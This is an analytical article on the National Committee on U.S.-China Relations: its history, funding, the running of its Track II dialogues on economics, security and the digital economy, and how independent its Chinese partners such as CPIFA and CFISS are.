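# The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations: its unofficial dialogues and their Chinese partners

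## What is the National Committee, and what is a Track II dialogue?

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations is a private nonprofit organisation in New York that teaches Americans about China and arranges meetings between people from the two countries. Since 1984 it has also run closed-door talks between former officials, scholars and business people from both sides. Diplomats call such talks Track II dialogues. The participants speak for themselves and not for their governments. They also speak off the record, so nobody may publish or attribute what they say. In 2026 the Committee counted eight series of these talks, on subjects from military security to healthcare.

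A coalition of scholars and civic, religious and business leaders founded the Committee in 1966, when the United States and the People's Republic of China had no diplomatic relations. The founders wanted Americans to debate China policy and to be better informed about it. At first the Committee limited itself to public education and forums in the United States.

The National Committee moved into exchanges through table tennis. American players went to China in 1971, and the Chinese team made a return visit in 1972, landing in Detroit on 12 April and leaving from San Francisco on 30 April. According to the Committee's *Historic First*, this was the first delegation from the People's Republic to visit the United States. Seven senior officials travelled with the 13 players, and President Nixon, who had been to China that February, received the group on the White House lawn. The U.S. Table Tennis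 Association recruited the American opponents, while the Committee managed the tour and raised the money for it. The Rockefeller Archive Center, an outside source, also says the Committee sponsored the visit. Afterwards, by its own account, the Committee became the main organiser of public policy exchanges between the two countries.

### Who runs it and who pays

The Committee has more than 700 individual members and nearly 60 member firms. Its board mixes former officials, China scholars and executives, many of whom have dealt with China for a government or a company. Charlene Barshefsky, U.S. Trade Representative from 1997 to 2001, chairs the board, and Evan Greenberg, head of the insurer Chubb, is executive vice chair. The directors include Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; three former ambassadors to Beijing; the political scientists Elizabeth Economy and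 M. Taylor Fravel; and executives from Walmart, Disney and the chipmaker TSMC.

In 2024 the Committee took in about $7.0 million, 92% of it from contributions, and spent $7.6 million, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *National Committee On United States China Relations Inc*. Its income varies widely, from $13.1 million in 2016 to $2.6 million in 2018, for example. Its spending varies much less, and net assets of $20.2 million cover the gap in years when income is low.

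The largest regular gift on public record comes from the Starr Foundation, funded by the insurance fortune of C.V. Starr. The foundation's *The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations* puts the gift at $1 million a year, which would be about a seventh of the Committee's 2024 income, and lists the dialogue on the rule of law and human rights among the things the foundation funds. Maurice Greenberg, who heads the insurance company C.V. Starr & Co, is an honorary chair of the Committee. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, gave $750,000 in 2020 and again in 2023. InfluenceWatch's *National Committee on United States-China Relations* also lists Citadel Securities, Dalio Philanthropies, the Blackstone Group and the Henry Luce Foundation as leading supporters in December 2022. The U.S. State Department contributes too.

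The National Committee's funding policy bars support from any government, party, person or company in China, and from American firms under Chinese control. As an exception, a Chinese host may pay for an American group's transport, hotels and meals if the Committee tells the travellers who is paying. If the host is a government body, the State Department must also approve the payment in advance, unless the two sides have agreed to cover each other's local costs in turn.

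At least one dialogue nevertheless received Chinese corporate money. The organisers credited "generous support" from China CEFC Energy Company and two American donors in the joint text of the April 2016 energy dialogue, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus* (2016). The Committee's web page on the same meeting, *U.S.-China Track II Energy Dialogue*, lists only the American donors. The funding policy is undated, so the gift may have come before the ban.

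Sarah Beran succeeded Stephen Orlins, the Committee's president for 21 years, on 10 November 2026, the night of its 60th-anniversary gala. Beran was an American diplomat for 23 years, serving as deputy head of the embassy in Beijing and, in 2023 and 2024, as senior director for China and Taiwan at the White House National Security Council. In those posts, she was one of the officials whom Track II talks try to reach. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) credits her with negotiating the reopening of senior government channels with Beijing and with the first U.S.-China understanding on AI and nuclear command and control.

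### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

A dialogue's track number depends on who takes part. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which has run its own talks with Chinese institutes, defines the tracks roughly as follows.

**Track I** is official diplomacy, in which government and military representatives negotiate on behalf of their governments. The talks on AI between the U.S. and Chinese governments are an example. The two presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold these talks, and the teams first met in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Yang (2026) reports in *US officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the Committee's gala that the two countries were setting up a new AI dialogue.

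A **Track 1.5** dialogue includes some serving officials alongside outsiders. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, which is not a Committee event, met in Beijing in August 2026. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks sent participants, and the Asia Society was among the American participants, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The American delegates also met Wang Huning, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, according to Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026).

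A **Track II** dialogue excludes serving officials. Its participants get to know each other and develop ideas that officials may later use. In April 2026, eleven Americans and thirteen Chinese spent two days in Shanghai discussing trade and the economic outlook. Barshefsky led the Americans, and Tu Guangshao, a former deputy mayor of Shanghai, led the Chinese. The National Committee counts this as the 31st round of its economic dialogue, but *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026), published by its co-host, the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance, lists it as the 30th.

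In practice, the second and third of these formats differ only slightly. Many Track II delegates have held office and may hold it again. When the economic dialogue meets in the United States, the Chinese visitors normally go on to Washington to see officials at the State, Treasury and Commerce departments.

### Why governments with embassies want this

Unofficial dialogues are useful partly because they can continue when governments suspend official talks. In 2022 China suspended official climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Regular talks between the two militaries on safety at sea also stopped that year over American dealings with Taiwan and resumed later, according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US militaries hold fresh talks*. On 27 and 29 September 2022, less than two months after Pelosi's visit, American and Chinese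 specialists met by video for the Committee's climate finance dialogue. They discussed carbon markets and green projects in third countries and sent a joint report to both governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Climate Finance*.

The other part is candour, because a serving official has to defend the government's line. USIP described its own Beijing talks in 2013 as a way of getting past "intractable official government statements". Some questions are nearly impossible to raise officially. *US-China Dialogue Identifies Priority Areas for Climate Cooperation*, from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, describes a 2024 climate dialogue where delegates disagreed over whether an American emissions pledge made that year would survive a change of president. Any Chinese planner would want to know,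 but an American negotiator promoting the pledge could hardly give an honest answer.

The organisers naturally make a stronger case. On taking the chair, Barshefsky said the Committee's work is "a really nice-to-have" when times are good and "essential" in times like the present (*Former U.S. Trade Representative Charlene Barshefsky Elected Chair*). The September 2022 meeting supports her on access, but it is weaker evidence that anything changed because the experts met. A government that can suspend its own talks can also put pressure on the institutes and visa offices that unofficial talks depend on. The Committee's first series gives some idea of how durable such a channel is.

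### The first series, 1984 to 2002

The Committee calls its U.S.-China Dialogue the first formal instance of Track II diplomacy between the two countries. The word "formal" matters because private Americans and Chinese had already been meeting under the Committee's auspices for twelve years. The Dialogue was new because it was a standing forum, where leading citizens of both countries met with an agenda and expected to meet again.

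It opened in September 1984 at the Tarrytown conference centre outside New York City. The Chinese partner was the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), a state-linked body for unofficial diplomacy. The agenda had four items:

- the global strategic situation
- U.S.-China relations
- the international economy
- "the problems of technology transfer"

The last of these is still the most current, since the Committee's digital economy dialogue was discussing semiconductors in October 2025. The Committee's second account titled *Historic First*, which covers the dialogue (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Historic First*), describes the discussions as spirited and the atmosphere as warm, and says that the Chinese side issued an invitation for the following autumn before the meeting ended. No independent record of the meeting is available to check this account.

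The format hardly changed afterwards. The two delegations talked for three days, and then the visitors travelled for three to five more and met senior figures in the host government. In 1984 the Chinese group went to San Francisco, New York, Washington and Los Angeles. In Washington it met Vice President George H.W. Bush, Secretary of State George Shultz, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, the national security adviser Robert McFarlane and several senators, including Howard Baker and Ted Stevens. Few private visitors meet so many senior figures in one trip, and these meetings probably mattered as much to the Chinese side as the three days of talks at Tarrytown.

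The Committee says the series was meant to let participants learn from each other and "grow more comfortable with each other", so that the two sides could later discuss difficulties more easily. It is hard to check whether the series met this modest goal. The later dialogues aim for something more concrete, usually a joint document for both governments.

Eleven full sessions took place, plus a "mini dialogue" in 1999, with the two countries taking turns as host for most of the run. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, joined as co-sponsor in 1996 and 1997. Set against the political calendar, the Committee's list of dates shows a channel that bent under pressure and mostly held:

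- **1990.** The fourth dialogue met in China from 25 February to 1 March, less than nine months after the army's killing of protesters in Beijing, when Washington had formally suspended high-level contacts. Nearly three years had passed since the third, and at five days it was the shortest of the full sessions.
- **1995.** The organisers postponed the December session. The Committee gives no reason, but relations were very bad that year: Taiwan's president had visited the United States in June, and China had then fired missiles into waters near the island. The session went ahead the following June.
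- **1998.** They postponed again, also without a stated reason. Political tension is a poor explanation this time, because President Clinton made a state visit to China that summer.
- **1999.** The mini dialogue met in China in late June, seven weeks after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and Beijing broke off official talks on arms control and human rights.

So the series met in two of the worst periods of those decades, in 1990 and 1999, though only for a few days each time, and it probably did not meet in a third. The last session ran from 13 to 23 June 2002 in the United States. The Committee's anniversary history gives 2001 as the series' last year, but the dated list is more specific and more likely to be right. CPIFA has since returned to the format. In February 2026 it co-hosted the third meeting of a "senior-level" Track II in New York with a delegation led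 by Evan Greenberg, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Da Wei Attends the Third Meeting* (2026).

### The later series

By the time the general dialogue ended, the Committee had begun to replace it with talks on single subjects. The Committee's *Dialogue* gives most of the starting years below, and its *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Maritime Issues & International Law* gives the date for maritime law. The Committee's 2026 anniversary history lists all of these talks except those on energy as current, along with a newer dialogue on people-to-people issues.

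Recent meetings confirm that several of the dialogues are still active. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *News* reports the latest security session, the Peking University Institute for Global Health and Development's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare* reports the latest healthcare session, and the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) reports the latest digital economy session. The climate finance dialogue may no longer be active, as its programme page lists no session after September 2024.

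| Subject | Began | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | 1999 | Active; latest session between September 2025 and June 2026 |
| Rule of law and human rights | 2009 | Active, according to the Committee |
| Economics | 2010 | Active; met in April 2026 |
| Maritime issues and international law | 2012 | Active, according to the Committee |
| Energy | 2013 | Inactive; last met in 2016 |
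| Healthcare | 2017 | Active; met in July 2025 |
| Digital economy | 2019 | Active; met in October 2025 |
| Climate finance | 2022 | Active according to the Committee; last listed session September 2024 |

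## How is a dialogue run, from choosing delegates to writing to governments?

Most of the National Committee's dialogues follow the same cycle. Each side picks a chair and a delegation, and the two groups talk in private for a day or two, then write a joint text for both governments. Before going home, the visitors usually meet current officials of the host country. The economic dialogue, which began in January 2010, is the best example because both the Committee and its Chinese partners have published accounts of it. The security dialogue is older and works somewhat differently.

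### Choosing chairs and delegates

The ideal chair is a former high official who can still get an appointment with a minister but does not have to defend a government's position. Carla Hills, U.S. Trade Representative under the first President Bush, led the American side of the economic dialogue from the early rounds until at least July 2022. Charlene Barshefsky, a later Trade Representative, had taken over by November 2024. Hills's usual counterpart was Qin Xiao, a former chairman of the conglomerate China Merchants Group.

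Apart from the chairs, the American delegation leans towards business. The July 2025 round in New York had 17 American and 10 Chinese participants, by the National Committee's count. The Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance's *SAIF and NCUSCR Co-Host 2025 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue* (2025) names 14 of the Americans. Seven come from companies and commercial research firms, including Citigroup, Moody's Analytics and the fund manager VanEck. Three are former trade or Treasury officials, three are scholars, and the last is Stephen Orlins, then the Committee's president. Another Chinese account, the Dishui Lake Advanced Finance Institute's *2025 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Is Successfully Held*, adds an executive from the insurer C.V. Starr & Co. That company's head, Maurice Greenberg, co-chaired the American side in 2011, when the Starr Foundation funded the dialogue, according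 to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *2011 Annual Report* (2012).

Executives can explain how a tariff or an export rule works in practice, but they may also have money at stake in what the group recommends. The digital economy dialogue's October 2024 agreement lists foreign-exchange quotas for insurance companies among the American complaints about China, an odd item in a paper on digital trade. A vice president of the insurer Chubb was on the American delegation, but the talks were off the record, so outsiders can't tell who asked for that item.

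### Serving officials in the room

Serving officials have attended the dialogues, although the Committee describes its delegates as former officials and outside experts. The Chinese delegate list for October 2024 includes You Jing, who ran the international cooperation office of the Beijing city government's economy and technology bureau. Huang Haizhou, a Chinese delegate in July 2025, was then a member of the central bank's monetary policy committee. On the American side, Brigadier General Karl Eikenberry took part in the December 2001 security talks while working on strategy for the Army staff, according to the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue*.

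The rule of law dialogue involved the two governments much more. Its December 2010 meeting in Xiamen drew people from China's legislature, supreme court and justice ministry, and from the U.S. federal courts and the Departments of Justice and Commerce, according to the Committee's newsletter, *Notes* (2011). The Committee calls this Track II, but under USIP's definitions it was Track 1.5. Having one city official among 21 delegates matters much less. Serving officials can report directly to their superiors, but they are less free to depart from the official line.

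### Keeping a core of the same people

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations says that the security dialogue includes "a core of the same people" so that trust can grow. Participants also return in other dialogues. Five Americans attended both the January 2011 and July 2025 rounds of the economic dialogue: Hills, Orlins, the economists Nicholas Lardy and Mark Zandi, and the China scholar Barry Naughton. Yao Yang, an economist on the Chinese side, also attended both. In the digital economy dialogue, seven of the eight Americans and eight of the 16 Chinese on the October 2025 list had also been on the 2024 list.

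The Committee credits this familiarity with making the talks candid. It is also useful because some delegates go back into government. Kurt Campbell and Evan Medeiros both travelled with the security delegation in June 2008 (Perry, Prueher and colleagues, 2008, *Report of the Strategic Security Issues Delegation to Taiwan*). By January 2010 Campbell was an assistant secretary of state and Medeiros was the White House's director for China, and both met the dialogue's delegation as officials.

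People who meet with a delegation can later join it. In January 2011 the Chinese economists had dinner in Washington with Justin Lin, then chief economist of the World Bank. Five years later Lin was a member of their delegation, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Economic Dialogue* (2016).

The drawback of having the same people return is that the group stays narrow. Those who return for 14 years mostly believe in this kind of contact, and they fill seats that could go to newcomers or sceptics.

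### Taking turns as host

For its first decade, the economic dialogue normally met in New York in winter and Beijing in summer. Alternating splits the work of hosting and lets each delegation meet the other side's officials in turn. The host side can also end up with more participants. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes participants in the digital economy dialogue as "evenly divided", and that dialogue's first meeting, in March 2019, had ten on each side. The Washington meeting of October 2024 had 11 Americans and 10 Chinese, but the Beijing meeting a year later had 8 Americans and 16 Chinese.

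The economic and security dialogues met by video during the pandemic. After the May 2021 security session, the participants agreed that meeting in person was much more productive. The economic dialogue has since resumed meeting in person, but less often than before. The Committee still calls it semi-annual but lists only one round each for 2025 and 2026.

### The closed sessions

In July 2025 the economic delegates spent two days on keynote speeches and open discussion. Each round tends to cover the economic outlook, trade relations, and what the organisers call "economic coexistence". In 2025 the group also discussed tariffs, AI in financial systems, and stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar). The April 2026 round in Shanghai added a session on industrial policy and state investment, according to the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance.

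Privacy encourages frank talk, but it also keeps the public from learning whether the case for lower tariffs came from an economist or an importer, or whether any Chinese delegate departed from Beijing's position.

Public events held alongside the talks partly make up for this. In January 2011, several Chinese delegates spoke at the New York Stock Exchange to more than 300 guests and three dozen journalists. At a similar forum in January 2020, the delegate Gao Shanwen said that the trade war was fundamentally about the two countries' different economic systems, and that market reforms in China could ease it. *2020 China-US Track II Economic Dialogue* (2020), published by Peking University's National School of Development, reports his remarks, so delegates could express at least some frank views in public.

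### Writing a consensus agreement

The digital economy dialogue's October 2025 agreement shows how a joint text is organized. It opens with the events of the past year, then covers semiconductors, artificial intelligence, wireless networks and possible official talks. Each part starts with findings, often introduced by "both sides agreed", and ends with recommendations. The agreement makes 20 recommendations in all. For example, the delegates found that American limits on advanced AI chips would probably continue. They then proposed a joint technical body to clarify which exports need a licence on security grounds, and a procedure for taking companies off control lists. The agreement ends with the names and affiliations of both delegations' members but does not identify who drafted it.

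The drafters have several ways of handling disagreement:

- **Attribution.** The 2025 text says that Chinese participants saw Beijing's limits on rare earth exports as a response to American chip controls. It does not say that the Americans agreed.
- **Separate accounts.** The 2024 text gives each side its own paragraph of complaints about the other government.
- **Requests to one government.** The 2025 text asks Washington to consider easing visas for Chinese scholars attending conferences. The 2024 text suggests that Washington consider investigating Chinese subsidies to carmakers, which is a surprising thing for a Chinese delegation to accept.

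The result is more informative than a bland communiqué, but it does not show how much each delegate cares about each point. A reader cannot tell whether both sides believe a paragraph or one side accepted it in exchange for a paragraph of its own.

Agreeing on the text can take months. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *美中数字经济二轨对话 共识* (2019), the Chinese version of the March 2019 digital economy agreement, appears to have gone online that August. The file name of the October 2024 agreement is dated 11 March 2025, and the October 2025 agreement appears to have gone online in April 2026.

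The drafters were still making changes well after the delegates had gone home, in a field where export rules can change within weeks. The text from the October 2024 meeting mentions a Chinese investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia that began in December 2024, and the text from the October 2025 meeting mentions a TikTok deal reached after that meeting. These details are better evidence of late drafting than upload dates, since governments may get a text before the public does.

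The economists seem to have worked faster. The National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Consensus* (2017) records a meeting held on 4 January and apparently went online in February.

### The switch to internal notes in 2019

The economic dialogue no longer publishes such texts. The Committee's website lists twelve of its consensus agreements, from March 2012 to January 2019. The last, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Consensus Agreement* (2019), says that economists generally dismiss the bilateral trade deficit, which the Trump administration had stressed in negotiations, as "inconsequential" for a country like the United States. It also criticises China's "enormous subsidies" for frontier technologies and says that state-owned firms on average hold back the country's productivity growth.

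Six months later the group met in Beijing and instead wrote internal notes, which went to both governments. The Committee gives no reason for the change. *China-US Track II Economic Dialogue 2019 Held in Beijing* (2019), from its partner, the National School of Development at Peking University, gives none either and says only that the results would go to "relevant departments" of the two countries.

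The trade war is the most likely explanation. Official negotiations had broken down that May, and a public text criticising either government's position could have embarrassed the people who signed it. The Committee's digital economy dialogue issued its first two agreements the same year, so the Committee had no general objection to publishing.

The Committee's later descriptions are inconsistent. It says the two sides "published" notes after three rounds between December 2020 and July 2022, but it links to none of them. It does not mention notes in its entries for the three most recent rounds, from November 2024 to April 2026.

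The consensus agreements allowed outsiders to compare the group's advice with what governments later did. For the economic dialogue, that has been nearly impossible since 2019, though notes may well be more candid than a negotiated public text.

### Delivering the advice

The first economic agreement, from January 2010, reached both governments as they prepared for that year's Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which was then their main annual official meeting. Commerce Secretary Gary Locke also invited the American participants to Washington for a briefing.

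The organisers give slightly different accounts of who sends what to the two governments. The Committee says it shares the text with agencies in both governments, while Peking University says each side submits recommendations to its own government.

The visits to officials let delegates argue for their advice in person and hear how policy is changing. The table shows the official contacts that the organisers list for selected economic rounds. The information for 2011 comes from the National Committee's newsletter, that for 2019 from Peking University, and the rest from the National Committee's list of sessions.

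| Round | Official contacts listed |
|---|---|
| January 2011, New York | Commerce Secretary Locke; Federal Reserve governor Kevin Warsh; State, Treasury and White House officials; two members of Congress |
| July 2019, Beijing | Central bank governor Yi Gang |
| October 2023, Beijing | Foreign and commerce ministries; the cabinet's Development Research Center |
| April 2024, New York | Commerce, Treasury and State Departments; National Economic Council; U.S. Trade Representative's office |
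| November 2024, Beijing | Central bank; finance ministry |
| July 2025, New York | None |
| April 2026, Shanghai | U.S. Embassy; Shanghai Financial Court |

The Committee's accounts mention no ministry after November 2024, though they may leave some meetings out. For the July 2025 trip, two Chinese accounts also list visits only in New York, to VanEck, the Council on Foreign Relations, an association of Chinese finance professionals and the Asia Society. One account is from the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance, which co-hosted the round, and the other is from the Dishui Lake Advanced Finance Institute, whose dean co-led the Chinese delegation. The delegation therefore probably skipped the usual day in Washington. In April 2026 the Americans visited policy think tanks, a Tesla factory and Starbucks' Chinese headquarters. Think tanks can pass messages to officials, but these visits clearly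 offered less direct access to government than the earlier rounds did.

### How the security dialogue differs

The security dialogue grew out of a period when the two militaries had little official contact. By its own account, the Committee sent groups of retired four-star officers to China in 1994 and 1996 because American sanctions after the 1989 killings in Beijing had damaged the relationship. It then partnered with the Preventive Defense Project, which former Defense Secretary William Perry and former Assistant Secretary Ash Carter ran from Stanford and Harvard.

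Perry and Carter had already met senior Chinese officers in Honolulu in July 1998, with money from the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation, according to the Belfer Center's *Preventive Defense Project Meets with Chinese Military Advisors*. Wang Daohan, one of the heads of the Chinese delegation, led Beijing's organization for contacts with Taiwan. He was also a senior consultant to CFISS, the series' regular Chinese partner, according to the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies' *Global Security Trends And U.S.-China Defense Relations*.

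The Committee joined for the 1999 meeting. On that trip the Americans met both China's president, Jiang Zemin, and Taiwan's, Lee Teng-hui, which serving American officials could hardly have done. They also visited Taiwan on later trips, and the Committee says they served as a trusted link between the two sides. The Belfer Center, Carter's base at Harvard, reports that Jiang called the series "the Track II" dialogue between the United States and China.

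The Committee mentions no joint text for any security session. After the 2008 trip, the Americans wrote their own report. Without a text to negotiate, the delegates can spend all their time on discussion, but they leave outsiders even less to examine than the economists do.

The Committee's list of officials met on these trips needs checking. For June 2011 it names Chen Shui-bian as Taiwan's president, but Chen left office in 2008. According to the annual report for 2011, the group met President Ma Ying-jeou, and also State Councillor Dai Bingguo in Beijing.

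The 2008 entry looks wrong too. It lists Premier Wen Jiabao and Defence Minister Cao Gangchuan, but Cao had stepped down that March. The summary of the trip report by Perry and colleagues names neither man and lists several senior generals instead. The names in both doubtful entries closely match those for the January 2005 trip, so someone may have copied them from that entry.

The Committee says that the group meets every 12 to 18 months "with occasional exceptions", but by its own dates, the four gaps between meetings from June 2011 to October 2023 lasted 29 to 50 months. The longest gap followed a March 2017 session in Shanghai, which took advantage of a private visit by Perry and lasted less than a day. The previous full meeting was in January 2014, so the group went more than seven years without one.

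The Committee restarted the dialogue by video in May 2021 as the only American organiser, with 15 people on each side. Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, and Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, became the American co-chairs. The Committee attributes the change to Perry's retirement and Carter's death, but Carter died in October 2022, more than a year after the restart.

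The first in-person meeting after the restart took place in Honolulu in March 2024, with ten Americans and eight Chinese. Both delegations spent an afternoon at U.S. Indo-Pacific Command with its commander, Admiral John Aquilino, whose forces would fight any American war over Taiwan.

In October 2025 eleven Americans and fourteen Chinese met in Guiyang, in south-western China, to discuss Taiwan, the South China Sea, cybersecurity and contacts between the two militaries. Neither Hadley nor Dunford could travel, so Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once led the Pacific command, chaired instead. The Americans then went to Beijing, where they met Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, researchers from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences and a deputy head of the Communist Party's International Department, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The trip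 ended on 24 October, and four days later Blair led the American delegation at the digital economy dialogue, also in Beijing.

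## Who are the Chinese partners, and how independent are they?

The Chinese partners all appear to be closer to their government than the National Committee is to Washington, but some are much closer than others. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) has been an instrument of Chinese diplomacy since 1949, while the economists at Peking University have put their names to texts that criticise Beijing's industrial policy.

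### CPIFA and the foreign ministry

CPIFA began work in Beijing on 15 December 1949, less than three months after the founding of the People's Republic. Zhou Enlai, then premier and foreign minister, initiated it and remained its honorary president until his death. Chen Yi, the next foreign minister, became an honorary president in 1964.

Most Western governments did not recognise the People's Republic in 1949, so Chinese diplomats had few official counterparts in the West. But CPIFA could invite politicians, retired diplomats and scholars from those countries as private guests. It suspended its activities from 1969 to 1971, during the Cultural Revolution, and resumed them in 1972, the year of Nixon's visit. Over the next 30 years it hosted more than 4,000 Americans in China. For the first seven of those years, the United States and China had no formal diplomatic relations.

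CPIFA is what China calls a "people's organization", a label that also covers the national trade union federation. Such bodies are nominally separate from the government but work under the Communist Party's leadership. CPIFA has a Party committee and a Party secretary. It also has regional departments much like those of a foreign ministry, including one for Europe and one for North America and Oceania.

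The choice of presidents shows CPIFA's tie to the ministry more clearly. Wang Chao, who led CPIFA from 2019 to 2025, had been a vice foreign minister, and his successor, Wu Ken, had been ambassador to Germany. Wang also held a state role while running CPIFA, serving in March 2023 as spokesman for the annual session of China's national legislature.

### The senior-level dialogue

CPIFA was the Committee's partner in the general dialogue that ended in 2002. It now holds a newer series with an American delegation led by Evan Greenberg. Chinese sources translate the series' name as either the "high-level" or the "senior-level" Track II dialogue.

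The Committee's role in this series is unclear, as is when the series began. Chinese accounts introduce Greenberg as the executive vice chair of the Committee's board, but the Committee did not include the series among the eight it counted in 2026. Asia Business Daily's *US-China 'High-Level Track 2 Meeting' Held in Beijing* notes that the Chinese news site Pengpai covered the second meeting without saying when the first took place or who the American delegates were.

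That second meeting was in Beijing on 5 June 2025, with Wang Chao and Greenberg as co-chairs. It covered strategy, security, trade and the economy, according to Fudan University's Institute of International Studies' *Prof. Wu Xinbo Attends the Second Session* (2025). The third was in New York during a visit from 8 to 12 February 2026, by which time Wu Ken had replaced Wang. Six former officials were on the Chinese side both times:

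- Qiu Yuanping, a former executive deputy director of the office that serves the Party's top foreign affairs body
- Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington who now advises CPIFA
- Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of the central bank
- Fang Xinghai, a former vice chairman of the securities regulator
- Wang Yiming, a former deputy director of the cabinet's Development Research Center
- Yao Qin, a former deputy director of the military's office for international cooperation

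Wu Xinbo, a scholar of American affairs at Fudan University, and Li Shimo, a venture capitalist who founded the news site Guancha, also took part in both meetings, joining the second by video. Apart from the chair, the only new participant in New York was Da Wei, who directs a security studies centre at Tsinghua University.

The members of this group could brief almost any part of the Chinese leadership, and they could hardly have joined against the Party's wishes. Even the academic members have official ties. Wu's institute at Fudan describes itself as a key partner of the foreign ministry for policy research from 2025 to 2027.

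The two sides had different levels of access. In Beijing, Vice President Han Zheng received the Americans on the day of the meeting. The timing may have helped, as Presidents Trump and Xi spoke by phone for about 90 minutes that day and agreed to resume trade talks. In New York, the Chinese delegation met former senior officials, think tanks and business leaders, according to Tsinghua CISS, whose account mentions no serving American official.

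Han's remarks give some idea of what Beijing wants from the series. He told the visitors that relations were at a "crucial juncture", according to CGTN (2025), the international arm of China's state broadcaster. *Chinese VP Han Zheng meets US delegation* (2025), in the Party-owned Global Times, reports that he also hoped the dialogue would improve understanding of China in the United States. It doesn't mention any hope that China would understand the United States better. It does report that the American side called China's economic development admirable, without naming anyone. State media got a useful story from the courtesies around the talks, although the talks were private.

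### Other CPIFA dialogues with similar names

CPIFA also runs a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Its second meeting, on 7 August 2024, and its third, on 28 February 2025, took place by video. Wang Chao chaired the Chinese side each time. Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, led the Americans.

For the third meeting, CPIFA brought in people with more technical expertise than its own diplomats. The delegation included Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also included Liang Zhixiang, a senior vice president of the technology company Baidu; Mei Tao, the founder of the start-up HiDream.ai; and Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor and former deputy secretary-general of China's cabinet.

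The delegates discussed the current risks in AI governance and how to address them. Both sides thought the issue deserved "serious study and proper management" and were willing to keep talking, according to *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025) by the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA). CPIFA did not publish any specific recommendations the delegates may have agreed on.

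The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) does not name an American organiser for either meeting of the AI dialogue. For the later meeting, it says only that the American side drew on "a rotating set of leaders" from government and business. *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024), its account of the earlier one, uses the same wording. The National Committee does not count this dialogue among its own, so the Committee should not get credit for it.

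Another CPIFA series, the China-US Non-Government Leaders Dialogue, is even easier to confuse with the senior-level talks because a Greenberg leads the Americans in both. Maurice Greenberg, Evan's father, led the American group at the dialogue's second meeting, held by video in June 2023. Wang Chao led the Chinese group, which included former commerce minister Chen Deming, according to the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs' *China-U.S. Non-Government Leaders Dialogue Held Via Video Link*.

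Qiu Yuanping and Cui Tiankai were also in that group, and Cui attended both AI meetings. CPIFA therefore seems to rely on a few trusted former officials, whatever the subject. Counting each of its dialogues as a separate channel to Beijing would probably overstate the number of channels.

Henry Kissinger and Tang Jiaxuan, a former state councillor, chaired the first meeting of an older "high-level" Track II in Beijing in October 2009, according to Beijing Review (2023), a state-run magazine. Greenberg's series has its own numbering and does not appear to continue the older one.

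### Partners in the Committee's own dialogues

The partners in the Committee's regular dialogues include universities, think tanks, foundations and an investment fund. The table lists each partner's type and the clearest sign of official involvement in its dialogue.

| Partner | Type | Dialogue | Official involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFISS | Foundation for strategic studies | Security | A senior consultant to CFISS also led Beijing's body for contacts with Taiwan |
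| Peking University | State university | Economics in earlier rounds; healthcare | The former head of a state-owned conglomerate led the economic delegation |
| Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance | Finance school at a state university | Economics in recent rounds | A former executive vice mayor of Shanghai led the 2026 delegation |
| China-U.S. Green Fund | Investment fund | Digital economy | A Beijing city official was a delegate in 2024 |
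| National Institute for South China Sea Studies | Think tank in Hainan province | Maritime issues | A retired general from the defence ministry co-chaired three rounds |
| China Foundation for Human Rights Development | Foundation | Rule of law and human rights | Officials from the legislature, supreme court and justice ministry attended in 2010 |

The China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS) is the hardest partner to classify. It has arranged the security dialogue's talks on Taiwan and crisis management for more than two decades, which suggests close links to the Chinese military, but the evidence is circumstantial. Senior officers took part in the 1998 talks, and the Americans met military researchers in Beijing after the October 2025 session. A well-connected civilian body could have arranged both, so neither shows that the military controls or funds CFISS.

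The 2025 session aimed to find lasting "principles and mechanisms" for managing competition and preventing crises, according to the National Committee's *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*. Such ideas achieve little unless they reach the Chinese military, so the foundation's standing matters. A partner with no military connections would be more independent but probably much less useful.

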